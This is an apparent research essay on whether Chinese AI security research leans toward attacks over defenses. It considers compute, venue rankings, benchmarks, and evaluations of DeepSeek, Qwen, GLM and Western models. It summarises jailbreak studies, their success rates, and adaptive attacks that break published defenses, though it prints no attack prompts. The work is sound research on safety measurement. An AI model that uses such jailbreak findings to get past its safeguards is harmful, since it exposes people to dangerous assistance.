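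American export controls are the main reason to expect a Chinese disadvantage. They covered the A100 and H100 from 2022, the RTX 4090 and two chips made for the Chinese market from 2023, and a third such chip, the H20, from April 2025. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) lists these dates and tests whether discarded mining cards could ease the shortage, which suggests that it was serious for some researchers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the controls made AI development in China more costly and uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States also sanctioned several of China's national supercomputing centers, which provide shared computing, because of possible military use, and that Chinese owners may have become more secretive as a result. That would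 make academic access harder to measure from outside.

However, the best available figures on published work don't show that Chinese groups are short of compute. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They ranked each year's papers by the combined power of the largest set of GPUs each one reported. Of the papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top 20%, the highest share for any country. If Chinese groups were generally short of compute, fewer than 20% of their papers should have ranked that high.

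This doesn't prove that Chinese universities are better equipped than Western ones. The figure includes papers with company co-authors, and papers with any company involvement reported about 85% more GPU power than others from the same year, venue and topic. Only about half of the 13,921 papers named a GPU model that Chen and colleagues could identify. The country comparison also doesn't adjust for topic, and Chinese researchers' interest in models that combine images and text would raise their numbers. Groups with hardly any GPUs may not publish at these conferences. Still, explaining Chinese research by a lack of compute requires evidence of that lack, and the largest dataset suggests the opposite.

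### Whether scarce compute changes what people study

There is some evidence that academics avoid topics that need a lot of compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) covers 25 subfields and about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in compute-related words in a subfield's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the proportion of papers by purely academic teams. This could mean that academics left those subfields, or just that companies published more in them. The paper also describes academics turning to less compute-intensive research and to open models that companies have trained.

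That shift doesn't obviously favor attacks. A group that lacks the compute to pretrain a model can download one and look for jailbreaks, but it can also fine-tune that model to resist them, as Zhu and colleagues did. Scarce compute rules out defenses that require pretraining, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but most other defenses are still feasible.

Researchers could test the compute explanation by checking whether a group's attack share falls as its compute rises, in China and elsewhere. If the explanation is right, a well-equipped laboratory in Beijing should publish proportionally fewer attacks than a poorly equipped one in Ohio. If compute were the whole explanation, Chinese and Western groups with the same compute would have the same attack share.

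Nobody appears to have tested whether attacks are cheaper to research than defenses. Zhang's dataset has no figures on compute, and Chen and colleagues did not separate attacks from defenses. Someone could extract GPU counts from the papers in Zhang's dataset, but the compute used for a paper depends on its topic as well as on what the group owns, so it would be better to estimate each group's resources from its other papers.

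Even if all three premises were true, the effect could be small. Suppose attacks make up 65% of the attack and defense papers from groups with few GPUs and 55% of those from groups with more. If groups with few GPUs wrote 80% of the Chinese papers and 60% of the Western ones, the overall attack shares would be 63% and 61%. For that 2-point gap to reach 10 points, the attack share would have to be 50 points higher in groups with few GPUs than in groups with more, which is hard to believe when so many attacks and defenses cost about the same.

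## Rewards for new attacks and the pull of benchmarks

Even if an attack and a defense take the same number of GPU-hours, the attack may be much easier to publish. One convincing failure can be enough for an attack paper, while a defense has to hold up against future attacks and leave the model useful. This could help explain why attacks outnumber defenses in most worldwide collections. It could explain a difference between China and the West only if Chinese researchers were under more pressure to publish or responded to that pressure differently.

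### Why an attack is easier to publish

The claim in an attack paper is that some failure exists, while reviewers tend to read a defense paper as a claim that no attack of the relevant kind will succeed. Zhang gives this difference as one of several likely reasons for the imbalance. A single successful attack can prove the first claim and refute the second.

If each of ten attacks has an independent 10% chance of breaking a new defense, the defense has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving all ten. The other 65% of the time, at least one attacker has a result to publish. Against 20 attacks, the defense's chance of surviving falls to about 12%. Real attacks resemble one another, which makes the odds less uneven, but they still favor the attacker.

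Attack researchers also have more ways to be original. According to Zhang, they can find a new kind of weakness, apply a known technique to a new target, or show that a system fails under untested conditions. Each new model is another target. The release of the GPT models, for example, led to a surge of papers on membership inference, which means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Zhang cites a systematization paper by Meeus and colleagues, who found that many of these attack papers relied on weak or flawed evaluations. A new model is less useful to defense researchers, since reviewers will probably find it routine that an old filter still works.

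Security conferences invite new attacks. The 2026 call for papers of IEEE S&P lists attacks with novel insights, techniques or results as a separate topic, according to *中国计算机学会(CCF)推荐学术会议-A(网络与信息安全)*, a Chinese repost of the call. The call also lists mainly protective topics, such as authentication and access control. But the conference accepted only 257 of 1,740 submissions in 2025, and a surprising attack is an obvious way to stand out.

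Reviewers also expect more evidence from a defense than from an attack. An attack can be tested under lenient conditions. Zhang's example is federated learning, where attackers try to reconstruct private data from the updates that devices share, and often do best when each update comes from a single training example. A defense has to work in broader and more realistic settings, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less useful. It may also interfere with other defenses. A survey by Duddu and colleagues, which Zhang cites, shows that making a model more robust can weaken its privacy.

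An attack can also keep its prestige longer than a defense. Readers remember it as a discovery about how models behave, even after developers have fixed the weakness, but a defense looks like a failed repair once someone breaks it.

These are reasonable explanations, but Zhang supports them with examples from surveys rather than with data on what reviewers accept. A conference may publish more attacks because it receives more. Separate acceptance rates for attack and defense submissions would settle this. Someone could calculate them for ICLR, which makes its rejected submissions public. Rates from the security conferences would be more informative, since the lead for attacks is larger there.

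There is some evidence that weak testing gets past reviewers in protective research too. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined all 72 papers centered on language models that leading security and software engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024, checking for nine common pitfalls, such as test data that the model had probably seen in training. Every paper had at least one, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found. Rates were highest in papers that use language models to find or repair software vulnerabilities, which is protective work, though for ordinary programs rather than AI systems.

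### Defenses that fail against adaptive attacks

Reviewers have good reason to distrust new defenses. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned its attacks to each defense instead of reusing a standard set. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

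This result makes the high standard for defenses seem less like prejudice. If reviewers relaxed it, journals and conferences would publish many defenses that don't work. It might be fairer to raise the standard for attacks, for example by expecting tests against a well-defended model as well as an undefended one.

When papers are counted by main contribution, *The Attacker Moves Second* is one attack paper, and the 12 papers whose defenses it tested are still 12 defense papers. A country could therefore have a low attack share because its researchers publish many defenses that would fail a serious test.

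### Whether more defense papers would help

Zhang considers the reply that a developing field needs more attacks than defenses, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and a premature defense may give people false confidence. Proofs that a model resists attack, for instance, depend on earlier attack research to define what the model must resist. Attack research can also be reassuring. One of the surveys Zhang sorted, by Du and colleagues, shows that some ways of recovering private data from federated learning are less dangerous than earlier papers suggested.

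Zhang accepts this argument for new subjects but not for adversarial examples, membership inference or model copying, where researchers have spent years classifying the threats. In those areas, another attack is probably worth less than a better defense. Jailbreaks seem to fall in between. Research on them is only a few years old, but one method has already appeared under 29 names, which suggests that at least part of the subject has been well explored.

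Another reply is that the bottleneck is deployment. Many defenses have been proposed, but they may slow a system down, cost too much or require changes to hardware and working routines. More papers would do little to fix that. Zhang concedes that this may be true in some areas, and that engineering and maintenance deserve more support there. But Zhang still wants more public research on defense, because other researchers can't check or build on a company's private methods. Zhang leaves open which rewards would encourage that research.

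Both replies matter for judging Chinese groups. A laboratory in Hangzhou may help defenders more by publishing ten attacks on a new kind of AI agent than by publishing ten defenses that are impractical to run, even though the defenses would make its ratio of attacks to defenses look better.

### The Chinese list of ranked venues

Chinese and Western researchers submit to the same international conferences, so the reviewers' taste for attacks affects them all. But how much a researcher gains from an acceptance can differ. In China, much of the gain depends on whether the conference or journal is in class A, B or C on a list by the China Computer Federation (CCF), the national society for computer scientists.

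The federation issued the first list in 2010 and has kept revising it, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *我国学术期刊自主评价体系入选全球受信任期刊列表* (Liu, 2026). The seventh edition dates from March 2026, according to *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)* (NeverGpDzy, 2026).

In security, class A includes the four large conferences (CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security) and the cryptography conferences CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT, according to Beijing Jiaotong University's *北京交通大学“网络空间安全”一级学科推荐国际会议和期刊列表* (2025), which predates the seventh edition by a few months. In AI, class A consists of AAAI, ACL, CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, according to Jishuzhan's *CCF评级AI方向整理*. ICLR seems to be a recent addition. An apparently older list in the China Computer Federation's *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术刊物* has IJCAI, another general AI conference, in its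 place.

Class A of the federation's list doesn't obviously favor attacks. It includes the security and vision conferences where attacks outnumber defenses in Zhang's sample, but also the general AI conferences where defenses are slightly ahead, so a defense paper at NeurIPS ranks as high as an attack paper at USENIX Security.

Universities can change that balance when they adapt the list. For cybersecurity researchers, Beijing Jiaotong University puts class A conferences in security, computer architecture and networks in a higher category, A+, and the other class A conferences, including the AI ones, in category A. A security researcher there would therefore get more credit for publishing a good defense at CCS than at NeurIPS, but would face reviewers who seem to prefer attacks. If many universities did the same, this could raise the share of attacks among the papers from Chinese security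 laboratories. But American security researchers also care most about the big security conferences, even though they have no such list.

### Degrees, promotion and the reforms since 2018

The influence of a conference list depends on how universities use it. Tsinghua explicitly linked its list to graduation. Its degree committee drew up the ranked *TH CPL* in 2019 for its basic requirements on students' research output, again placing the four large security conferences in class A. Peking University's AI discipline automatically recognizes every class A and B venue in the newest CCF edition, according to its *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*. In a social media post, the journal IRRJ (2026) remarked that Chinese universities often don't "count" papers in venues outside the list. That is one journal's impression, but it matches a common complaint.

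Researchers plan around the list too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* lists class A conferences with their 2026 submission deadlines.

The government has tried to discourage paper counting. In 2018, several ministries and national academies began a campaign against judging researchers only by their papers, job titles, degrees and awards. In February 2020, the education and science ministries told universities to stop basing rewards directly on papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journals, and to look at a few representative works instead. But the science ministry's measures recognized papers presented at leading conferences as high-quality work. For computer scientists, the reforms probably reduced the value of ordinary journal articles much more than the value of class A conference papers.

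The library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences will not update its widely used journal ranking from 2026 onward, according to XJTLU Library's *Notice on Accessing the CAS Journal Ranking* (2026). Beijing Jiaotong University had used that ranking alongside the CCF list to grade papers. Universities that used both may now rely even more on the CCF list.

Some universities still advertise large numbers of papers. A news item from Peking University names professors with more than ten papers each at leading conferences. One of them, Yang Yaodong, has 14, and his best-known safety research is on alignment. The 14 papers may not all be about safety, but his record shows that a researcher doesn't have to specialize in attacks to do very well under a system that counts papers.

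### Hiring and tenure in the West

Western universities reward papers at the same conferences. An American assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, and the decision depends heavily on letters from senior researchers elsewhere. A young researcher with no papers at leading conferences is unlikely to get strong letters. Many Chinese universities have adopted a similar system, with fixed-term contracts that end if the researcher isn't promoted.

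China's reforms have much the same aim as Western campaigns against judging researchers by how many papers they publish. In 2015, the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments, recommended judging job candidates on their best one or two publications and candidates for tenure on three to five, presumably because hiring committees were looking at totals. In Europe, hundreds of universities and funders have signed the 2022 Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, which commits them to rely mainly on expert judgment and to stop misusing publication metrics.

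The most plausible difference between Chinese and Western departments is how mechanically they give credit. Someone writing a tenure letter can say that one paper is worth five others, but a ranked list gives every class A paper the same credit, which rewards whatever a group can finish soonest with the least risk of rejection. If attacks are quicker and less likely to be rejected, groups evaluated by such a list have more reason to choose them. How much more depends on how strictly Chinese departments apply their lists and how often Western committees count papers despite their stated principles.

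The list's pull seems to have limits. Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to IJCAI in 2026 after the federation downgraded it, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. If researchers followed the list as strictly as people often assume, the downgrade should have had a visible effect. But this is only one conference, some universities may still have been using the old ranking, and submissions to AI conferences have grown so quickly that a steady number could hide a loss of interest.

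### How much a stronger incentive could change

Reviewers' preference for attack papers and researchers' response to that preference separately affect which papers are published. For example, if a conference accepted 25% of attack papers and 15% of defense papers, every country whose researchers submitted equal numbers of each would have an attack share of 62.5% among its published papers, even if nobody there had chosen attacks for an easy acceptance.

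If researchers in another country are under more pressure and submit 60 attacks for every 40 defenses, attacks will make up 71% of their published papers. The stronger incentive explains the 9-point difference between the two countries, but not the 12.5 points above an even split that they have in common.

The reward for novelty is a plausible explanation for why attacks outnumber defenses overall, but a much weaker explanation for any difference in China. A direct test would follow individual researchers. If pressure to publish pushes people toward attacks, the share of their papers that present attacks should fall once they have a permanent post, and it should fall further in China if the pressure there is greater. Age and changing research fashions would complicate the comparison, but publication lists and promotion dates are often public.

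### How benchmarks make a new attack easy to claim

A jailbreak benchmark provides a fixed set of harmful requests and a way to score the answers. Anyone with a new attack can test it on the same requests as earlier attacks and report a higher success rate. This gives young researchers a clear goal and reviewers a simple reason to accept the paper.

Chen and colleagues at China Telecom built a typical benchmark, with 342 requests in 12 risk categories and results for 14 models. They count an attack as successful only if the answer both breaks the safety policy and addresses the attacker's request.

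Each of the 342 requests accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of the attack success rate. If they are a fair sample of the harmful things people might ask, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. An attack that scores 63% could look like an improvement over one that scores 60% even if the two are equally good.

Testing a new attack on many models makes a lucky win almost certain. If the attack is only as good as the best old one, and each model is in effect a coin toss between them, the new attack will come out ahead on at least one of 14 models more than 99.9% of the time. A careful author reports all 14 results rather than putting just the best one in the abstract.

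Differences in the software and the models can also produce a higher number. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of the 31 benchmarks in their study and found that only 39% supplied code that worked without changes. Of the 27 with public code, 21 used OpenAI's programming library, and six of those had problems with library versions. One of the two testers got the code to run by rewriting the calls to OpenAI's models and the other by patching the library, so their results might not have been comparable. Evertz and colleagues found that a model's resistance to jailbreaks also depends on which snapshot researchers use and how much they compress it.

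Researchers seem to choose benchmarks more for working code than for careful engineering. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks with working code had significantly more citations per day than those without available code, but standard measures of code quality made no detectable difference to citations. Only 6% of the benchmarks came with adequate ethical guidance. Working code helps people who want a quick comparison, and a new attack is often the quickest thing to compare.

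### Benchmarks for defenses and for other research

A defense paper can use the same requests and claim progress by lowering the attack success rate. Unlike an attack paper, it also needs at least one measurement of whether the model is still useful, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Chen and colleagues score usefulness as well as safety for this reason.

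Some benchmark designers have made defenses harder to compare by leaving them out. According to Chen and colleagues, two well-known toolkits, EasyJailbreak and HarmBench, include attacks but no set of defenses. EasyJailbreak came mainly from Fudan University and HarmBench mainly from American institutions, so the omission occurs in both countries. Chen and colleagues' own benchmark covers attacks and defenses, as do AISafetyLab and PandaGuard. This evidence suggests that Chinese benchmark builders have done a good deal to make defenses easier to test.

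Many benchmarks have nothing to do with attackers. In Chu and colleagues' collection, 13 of the 31 benchmarks are about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, compared with 12 about jailbreaks and six about prompt injection. Chinese groups have also built tests such as OpenEval, ToolSword and DeceptionBench, which measure dangerous tendencies or mistakes in a model's own behavior. Benchmarks like these count as neither attacks nor defenses, so publishing more of them would not change the attack-to-defense ratio.

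Benchmarks could explain a Chinese lean toward attacks only if they mattered more to Chinese attack researchers than to Western ones. Chu and colleagues compared regions rather than countries, and found no significant difference in how often people cite a benchmark or in the quality of its code. Someone could look up the country of every author of their 31 papers in an afternoon, but that would show only who builds benchmarks. To learn who relies on them, it would be more useful to sample Chinese and Western jailbreak papers and count how many offer a higher benchmark score as their main result.

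## Whether weakly protected domestic models invite attacks

Another possible explanation for a Chinese lean toward attacks is that Chinese researchers mainly study Chinese models, which have a reputation for being weakly protected. High attack success rates are easier to reach on weakly protected models, so the same effort may produce more attack papers. DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones, but this is less clear for other Chinese models. There is much less evidence that Chinese researchers mainly study Chinese models, or that doing so leads them to publish more attack papers.

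### Tests of DeepSeek's models

The starkest figures come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and the jailbroken model was nearly as competent as usual. The attacks took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The quickest had been posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked without changes.

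That study covered only one model, so it can't show that Chinese models are weaker than American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made that comparison in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The announcement openly favors American AI, but a more important limitation is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains, so the results don't reflect any guardrails on DeepSeek's own service.

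*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how much difference a guardrail can make in DeepSeek's own tests. The company wrote 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and randomly combined them with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful answers to direct questions | Harmful answers under jailbreaks | Refusals under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
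| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5 | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with guardrail | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with guardrail | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Without its guardrail, R1 was by far the weakest model. But Qwen2.5 was about level with GPT-4o, and V3 was only 6 points worse, so in early 2025 the extreme weakness was specific to R1 rather than common to Chinese models. R1's training in step-by-step reasoning may be the cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study led from Montreal, also found R1 substantially less safe than V3 and attributed its weakness to a lack of extensive safety training.

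The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so the fairest comparison is with the guarded DeepSeek models. These gave fewer harmful answers under jailbreaks than any American model in the table, though R1 did so by refusing nearly everything. But the jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to the guardrail would probably do better. China Media Project tried R1 on DeepSeek's website, where the guardrail was presumably running, and easily got instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. A trick that OpenAI had blocked long before worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These were informal tests, without a success rate.

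### Newer Chinese models and weak American ones

By 2026, Chinese models varied quite a lot in how well they resisted attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company that Tsinghua researchers founded as Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, both on their own and when combined with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on the model. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

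The same model never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In joint British and American tests, the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). These weaknesses are serious, but they offer little to a jailbreak researcher, because a model that does what it is asked has no refusals to defeat. Testing such a model naturally leads to an evaluation paper instead.

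The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was also much safer than the April version, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the test but had no say over the findings. Adaptive jailbreaks still cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, while guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most of all for biological risks. With guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

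Concordia AI also monitors leading models more broadly. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in May 2026, but Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold by August. Both can be true, because a more capable model is riskier even if its safeguards are no worse. The headlines don't separate Chinese models from American ones, so they are only weak evidence that Chinese safeguards are catching up.

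The choice of attacks can change a model's apparent rank. In tests that the cloud company Ubicloud published, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100 out of 100 against GCG and PAIR, two well-known attacks from 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5, although FAR.AI broke the same model almost every time. A vendor's figures deserve some caution, but developers have unsurprisingly learned to resist attacks that are three years old.

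Some American models are also weakly protected, so researchers who want an easy target don't need a Chinese model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a reusable jailbreak for four closed American models. A jailbreak counted as reusable if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost was $58 for a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

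### Weak safety training and open weights

Some Chinese models have weak safety training, so a cleverly worded request gets through. Many are also open-weight, so anyone who downloads them can alter them until they stop refusing. People often confuse these two problems when they call Chinese models easy to break. Better safety training helps with the first but doesn't remove the second. CAISI tested only what people can do through prompts, so it treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse.

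American companies also release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and anyone can strip out their refusals in the same way. Closed models may also be exposed if the company lets customers fine-tune them. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. The DeepSeek model was a version of Llama that DeepSeek had retrained, so it is hard to classify as Chinese or American.

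Academics have good reasons, unrelated to weak protection, to prefer open-weight models. They can measure what happens inside the model, keep an exact copy, and let others repeat the experiment. A company may fix a closed model before a paper about it appears, but as Struppek and colleagues point out, nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded. If Chinese researchers often attack Qwen, it may be because Qwen, like Llama, is convenient to study.

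### Which models researchers attack

The image attacks from Tsinghua and RealAI targeted Google and OpenAI models, and CipherChat targeted GPT-4, so early Chinese attack papers weren't limited to domestic targets. Many researchers wanted to understand these models in 2023, and a successful attack on one was likely to get attention.

After DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, researchers in both China and the West began studying it. The table lists six academic studies from that year.

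| Study | Where the authors work | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* | Mainly Beihang University, Beijing | Several DeepSeek models |
| SafeMLRM | University of Science and Technology of China, two Singapore universities | Five open models that reason over images and text, some built on Qwen |
| Report of an "infinite output" flaw | Peking University | DeepSeek-R1 |
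| Cisco and Pennsylvania study | Cisco, University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek-R1 |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | Mainly Mila and McGill University, Montreal | DeepSeek-R1 and V3, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 |
| *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* | Universities of Mondragon and Seville, Spain | OpenAI o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 |

The Chinese studies found both strengths and weaknesses. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the language models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. According to AI Safety in China, the SafeMLRM team found reasoning models 37.44% more likely to be jailbroken than the models they were built on, although they still gave a safe final answer in about 16% of the cases where their reasoning went wrong. The Peking University group found that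 an innocent question about paths in a tree, a structure in computer science, could make R1 reason without stopping, which is a reliability failure rather than a jailbreak.

The Western studies reported results at least as bad for DeepSeek. Within two weeks of R1's release, Fortune (2025) reported that the Cisco and Pennsylvania team had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the model and that all 50 worked. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini. The Montreal team also used R1 to write jailbreaks, some of which worked on Gemma and Llama.

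These six studies can't show how often each side attacks Chinese models, because most of them were designed to study DeepSeek. The main contribution of several is also an evaluation rather than an attack. They do show that Western academics were quick to test a Chinese model when it became famous.

Nobody appears to have counted the target models in a representative set of Chinese and Western attack papers. This would be manageable, since papers normally list the models they test. Ten papers from each side would be too few, because the shares that target Chinese models would have to differ by about 60 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. If the true shares were 60% and 30%, about 40 papers per side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The count would also need a rule for papers that test both GPT and Qwen, which may well be most of them.

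Chinese researchers have some reason to choose domestic models because foreign ones can be harder to access. DeepSeek's team found OpenAI's o1 hard to reach from mainland China and relied on OpenAI's published scores when comparing abilities. But the team did include o1 in its jailbreak tests, so it evidently could get access. A student in Wuhan may have more trouble than DeepSeek did, but can still download American models such as Llama or Gemma.

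Western researchers have been moving toward Chinese models for their own reasons. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that some companies give special access to researchers who study defense, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get (Hall 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Open models give those academics an alternative. Seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were also Chinese and open-weight, so a Western attack paper that ignored them would miss a large part of the market.

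### Legal and contractual risks

The choice of target may also depend on what researchers can safely publish. China's 2021 rules on security vulnerabilities in network products generally forbid publishing a flaw before the maker has a fix. Researchers who think earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the maker and report to the authorities. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the maker.

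It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under these rules. The rules seem designed for ordinary software, and waiting for a fix makes little sense when the flaw is in weights that people have already downloaded. They also don't single out Chinese products, so as written they give no more protection to Qwen than to GPT. If the rules do discourage anyone from publishing jailbreaks, they should reduce the number of Chinese attack papers, which would weaken the argument rather than support it.

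Chinese institutions seem reluctant to embarrass domestic companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and rated two high-risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT withheld the names in most of its results. In another test, an unnamed domestic model gave three times as much harmful output under attack. Companies may take part only if they are not named. Anonymity is not a general rule, however, because CAICT and Ant Group named R1 when they reported sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning, and a Chinese security platform covered the Peking University finding.

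Personal ties could matter more than the law. A Tsinghua student who finds a serious flaw in a Z.ai model may be writing about a former teacher's company, which could make the flaw easier to report privately or more awkward to publish. American universities have similar ties to American AI companies, though, so it isn't clear which country's researchers would be more reluctant to publish.

Contracts with model providers are a clearer risk for researchers. In the known example, an American company, OpenAI, closed China Media Project's accounts after the project's staff tried a single jailbreak prompt. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 has no account to lose, and the model's MIT License sets very few conditions. This should encourage researchers everywhere to attack open models, whether Chinese or American.

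### How an easy target affects a paper

Even if Chinese researchers mostly attack weak domestic models, they would not necessarily publish more papers, because an attack on a model that anyone can break is hard to present as a discovery. In DeepSeek's tests, ordinary jailbreaks got harmful answers from R1 without its guardrail 85.9% of the time. A new attack could raise that rate by at most 14 percentage points, compared with as much as 88 points on o1. A prompt from social media succeeded against V4-Pro 100% of the time, so a new method could offer only a lower cost or a better explanation of why the model fails.

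A weakly protected model may still help beginners. A student can get a striking result in an afternoon, and the first group to test a new model may be able to publish a paper using ordinary methods. But the advantage of being first doesn't last long, and R1's release showed that a team from Pennsylvania can gain it as easily as one from Beijing.

Weak models also invite defense research, because a defense can improve them more. When DeepSeek added a guardrail to R1, its rate of harmful answers under jailbreaks fell from 85.9% to 4.3%, or 82 points. No defense could have lowered o1's rate by more than 12 points. Open weights also help, because most methods of retraining a model require them. If easy domestic targets encouraged attack and defense papers equally, Chinese groups would publish more safety research, but the share of it on attacks would not change.

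Even if weak protections do lead researchers to write more attack papers, the effect on national totals would probably be small, as with scarce compute. Suppose the attack shares are again 65% and 55%, this time for papers on Chinese models and papers on other models. If 60% of Chinese papers and 30% of Western papers studied Chinese models, the overall attack shares would be 61% for Chinese papers and 58% for Western ones. With the same mix of papers, the national shares would differ by 10 points only if the attack share were about 33 points higher for papers on Chinese models than for papers on other models.

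Researchers could test whether weak protection invites attacks by labeling papers on Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and GPT as attacks or defenses, then checking whether the less protected models have a higher share of attacks. They wouldn't need to know where any author works. Comparing successive versions of one model would be a better test. V4 Pro, for example, became much safer between April and August 2026 but remained open-weight and Chinese. If weak protection invites attacks, they should make up a smaller share of the papers on the later version.

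## Defensive work done by companies and state institutes

Companies that run models build most of the defenses around them and often publish little about how these work. The people who made DeepSeek V4 Pro safer between April and August 2026 presumably worked at DeepSeek, so a count of university papers would probably miss their work. It would probably also miss the protections on ChatGPT and Claude. A country's universities might publish few defenses because nobody in the country is working on them or because companies are doing the work.

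### Why companies build the defenses

A company that runs a model can see how people try to misuse it, then change the model or its filters and soon find out whether the change worked. An academic usually has only a downloaded copy or a paid account.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that depends on this kind of access. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail and looks for its failures in live traffic and customer reports. For example, a bank might report that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling. Once Sangfor's staff confirm a failure, a group of AI agents writes about 4,000 new training examples, checks them and retrains the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. In two months, the system handled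 14 of 15 new threats on its own.

Researchers could hardly have done this study without Sangfor's traffic. Yet six of its eight authors list only universities, and the first author did the work as a Sangfor intern, so it counts as a Chinese university defense paper. It would not count if the two Sangfor employees had written it alone, and if no paper had been written, the guardrail would still protect the same customers but would not appear in any count of defenses.

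Companies have reasons not to publish their defensive work. A detailed account of a filter can help people get around it, and the training data may come from customers. Even companies that let anyone download a guardrail often keep its data private. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports that Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and YuFeng-XGuard, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen3, were all trained at least partly on in-house data.

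### Published company defenses

Western companies have released quite a few defenses. The guardrails in *TRACE* include several versions of Llama Guard and 2025 models from Nvidia and OpenAI. In early 2025, Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, which screen both requests and answers. Academics sometimes take part. WildGuard, an older guardrail also in *TRACE*, came from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI with co-authors at the University of Washington, so it would count as Western university output.

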